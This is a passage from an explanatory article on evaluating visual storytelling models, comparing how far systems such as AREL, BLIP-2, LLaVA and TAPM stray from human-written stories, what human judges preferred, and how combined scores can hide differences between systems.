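| BLIP-2 | 0.294 | 1.024 | 0.884 | 0.29 |
| AREL | 0.562 | 0.348 | 0.670 | 0.44 |

AREL's story described the fire with placeholders for unknown words and ended with "we all had a great time and had a great time". It was the farthest from the human story in this example, but BLIP-2 was the farthest on average over the whole test set. LLaVA had the lowest average distance, 0.16, followed by TAPM, a model about 50 times smaller than LLaVA, with 0.21. Surikuchi and colleagues ran every system with greedy decoding, whereas Wang and colleagues had used beam search for AREL, so the comparison may understate AREL's performance.

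A small distance does not guarantee a good story. Five people compared human stories with 100 from LLaVA and 100 from an improved version of TAPM. They preferred LLaVA's story in 16.6% of cases and TAPM's in 6.2%. They often preferred the human story, and in the remaining cases they judged the two equally good or equally bad. In one pair, all five chose a warm account of a couple's first meal after their wedding over a plain list of events at a dinner party, although the plain story scored higher for coherence, grounding and non-repetition. The judges said they valued emotion and a connecting plot, which none of the three scores measures directly.

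By 2025, some systems could write much more specific stories without a learned reward. *VIST-GPT* adapts a language model to VIST by training it to predict the next word. For five photographs of skateboarding, it wrote about friends practising tricks and said that one failed at a jump that another managed. AREL's story for the same photographs mentioned a park, a race and a nervous man, but no skateboard, and its last sentence was "This is a picture of a man." GLAC Net wrote about a ski resort. The researchers chose this example to present their own system, so it illustrates the older systems' errors but does not show how common they are.

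Newer studies often combine these measures with others, which can hide differences between systems. *MMCOMET* (2026), which adds everyday knowledge to storytelling models, reports a RoViST average of 82.2 for LLaVA and 77.7 for another system, SCO-VIST. LLaVA leads on grounding, coherence and non-repetition. But when the paper adds SPICE and three other text scores, the totals are almost equal, at 263.9 and 263.5. LLaVA with the added knowledge reaches 272.0. The total doesn't show whether a system repeats itself, writes incoherently or describes things that are not in the photographs.
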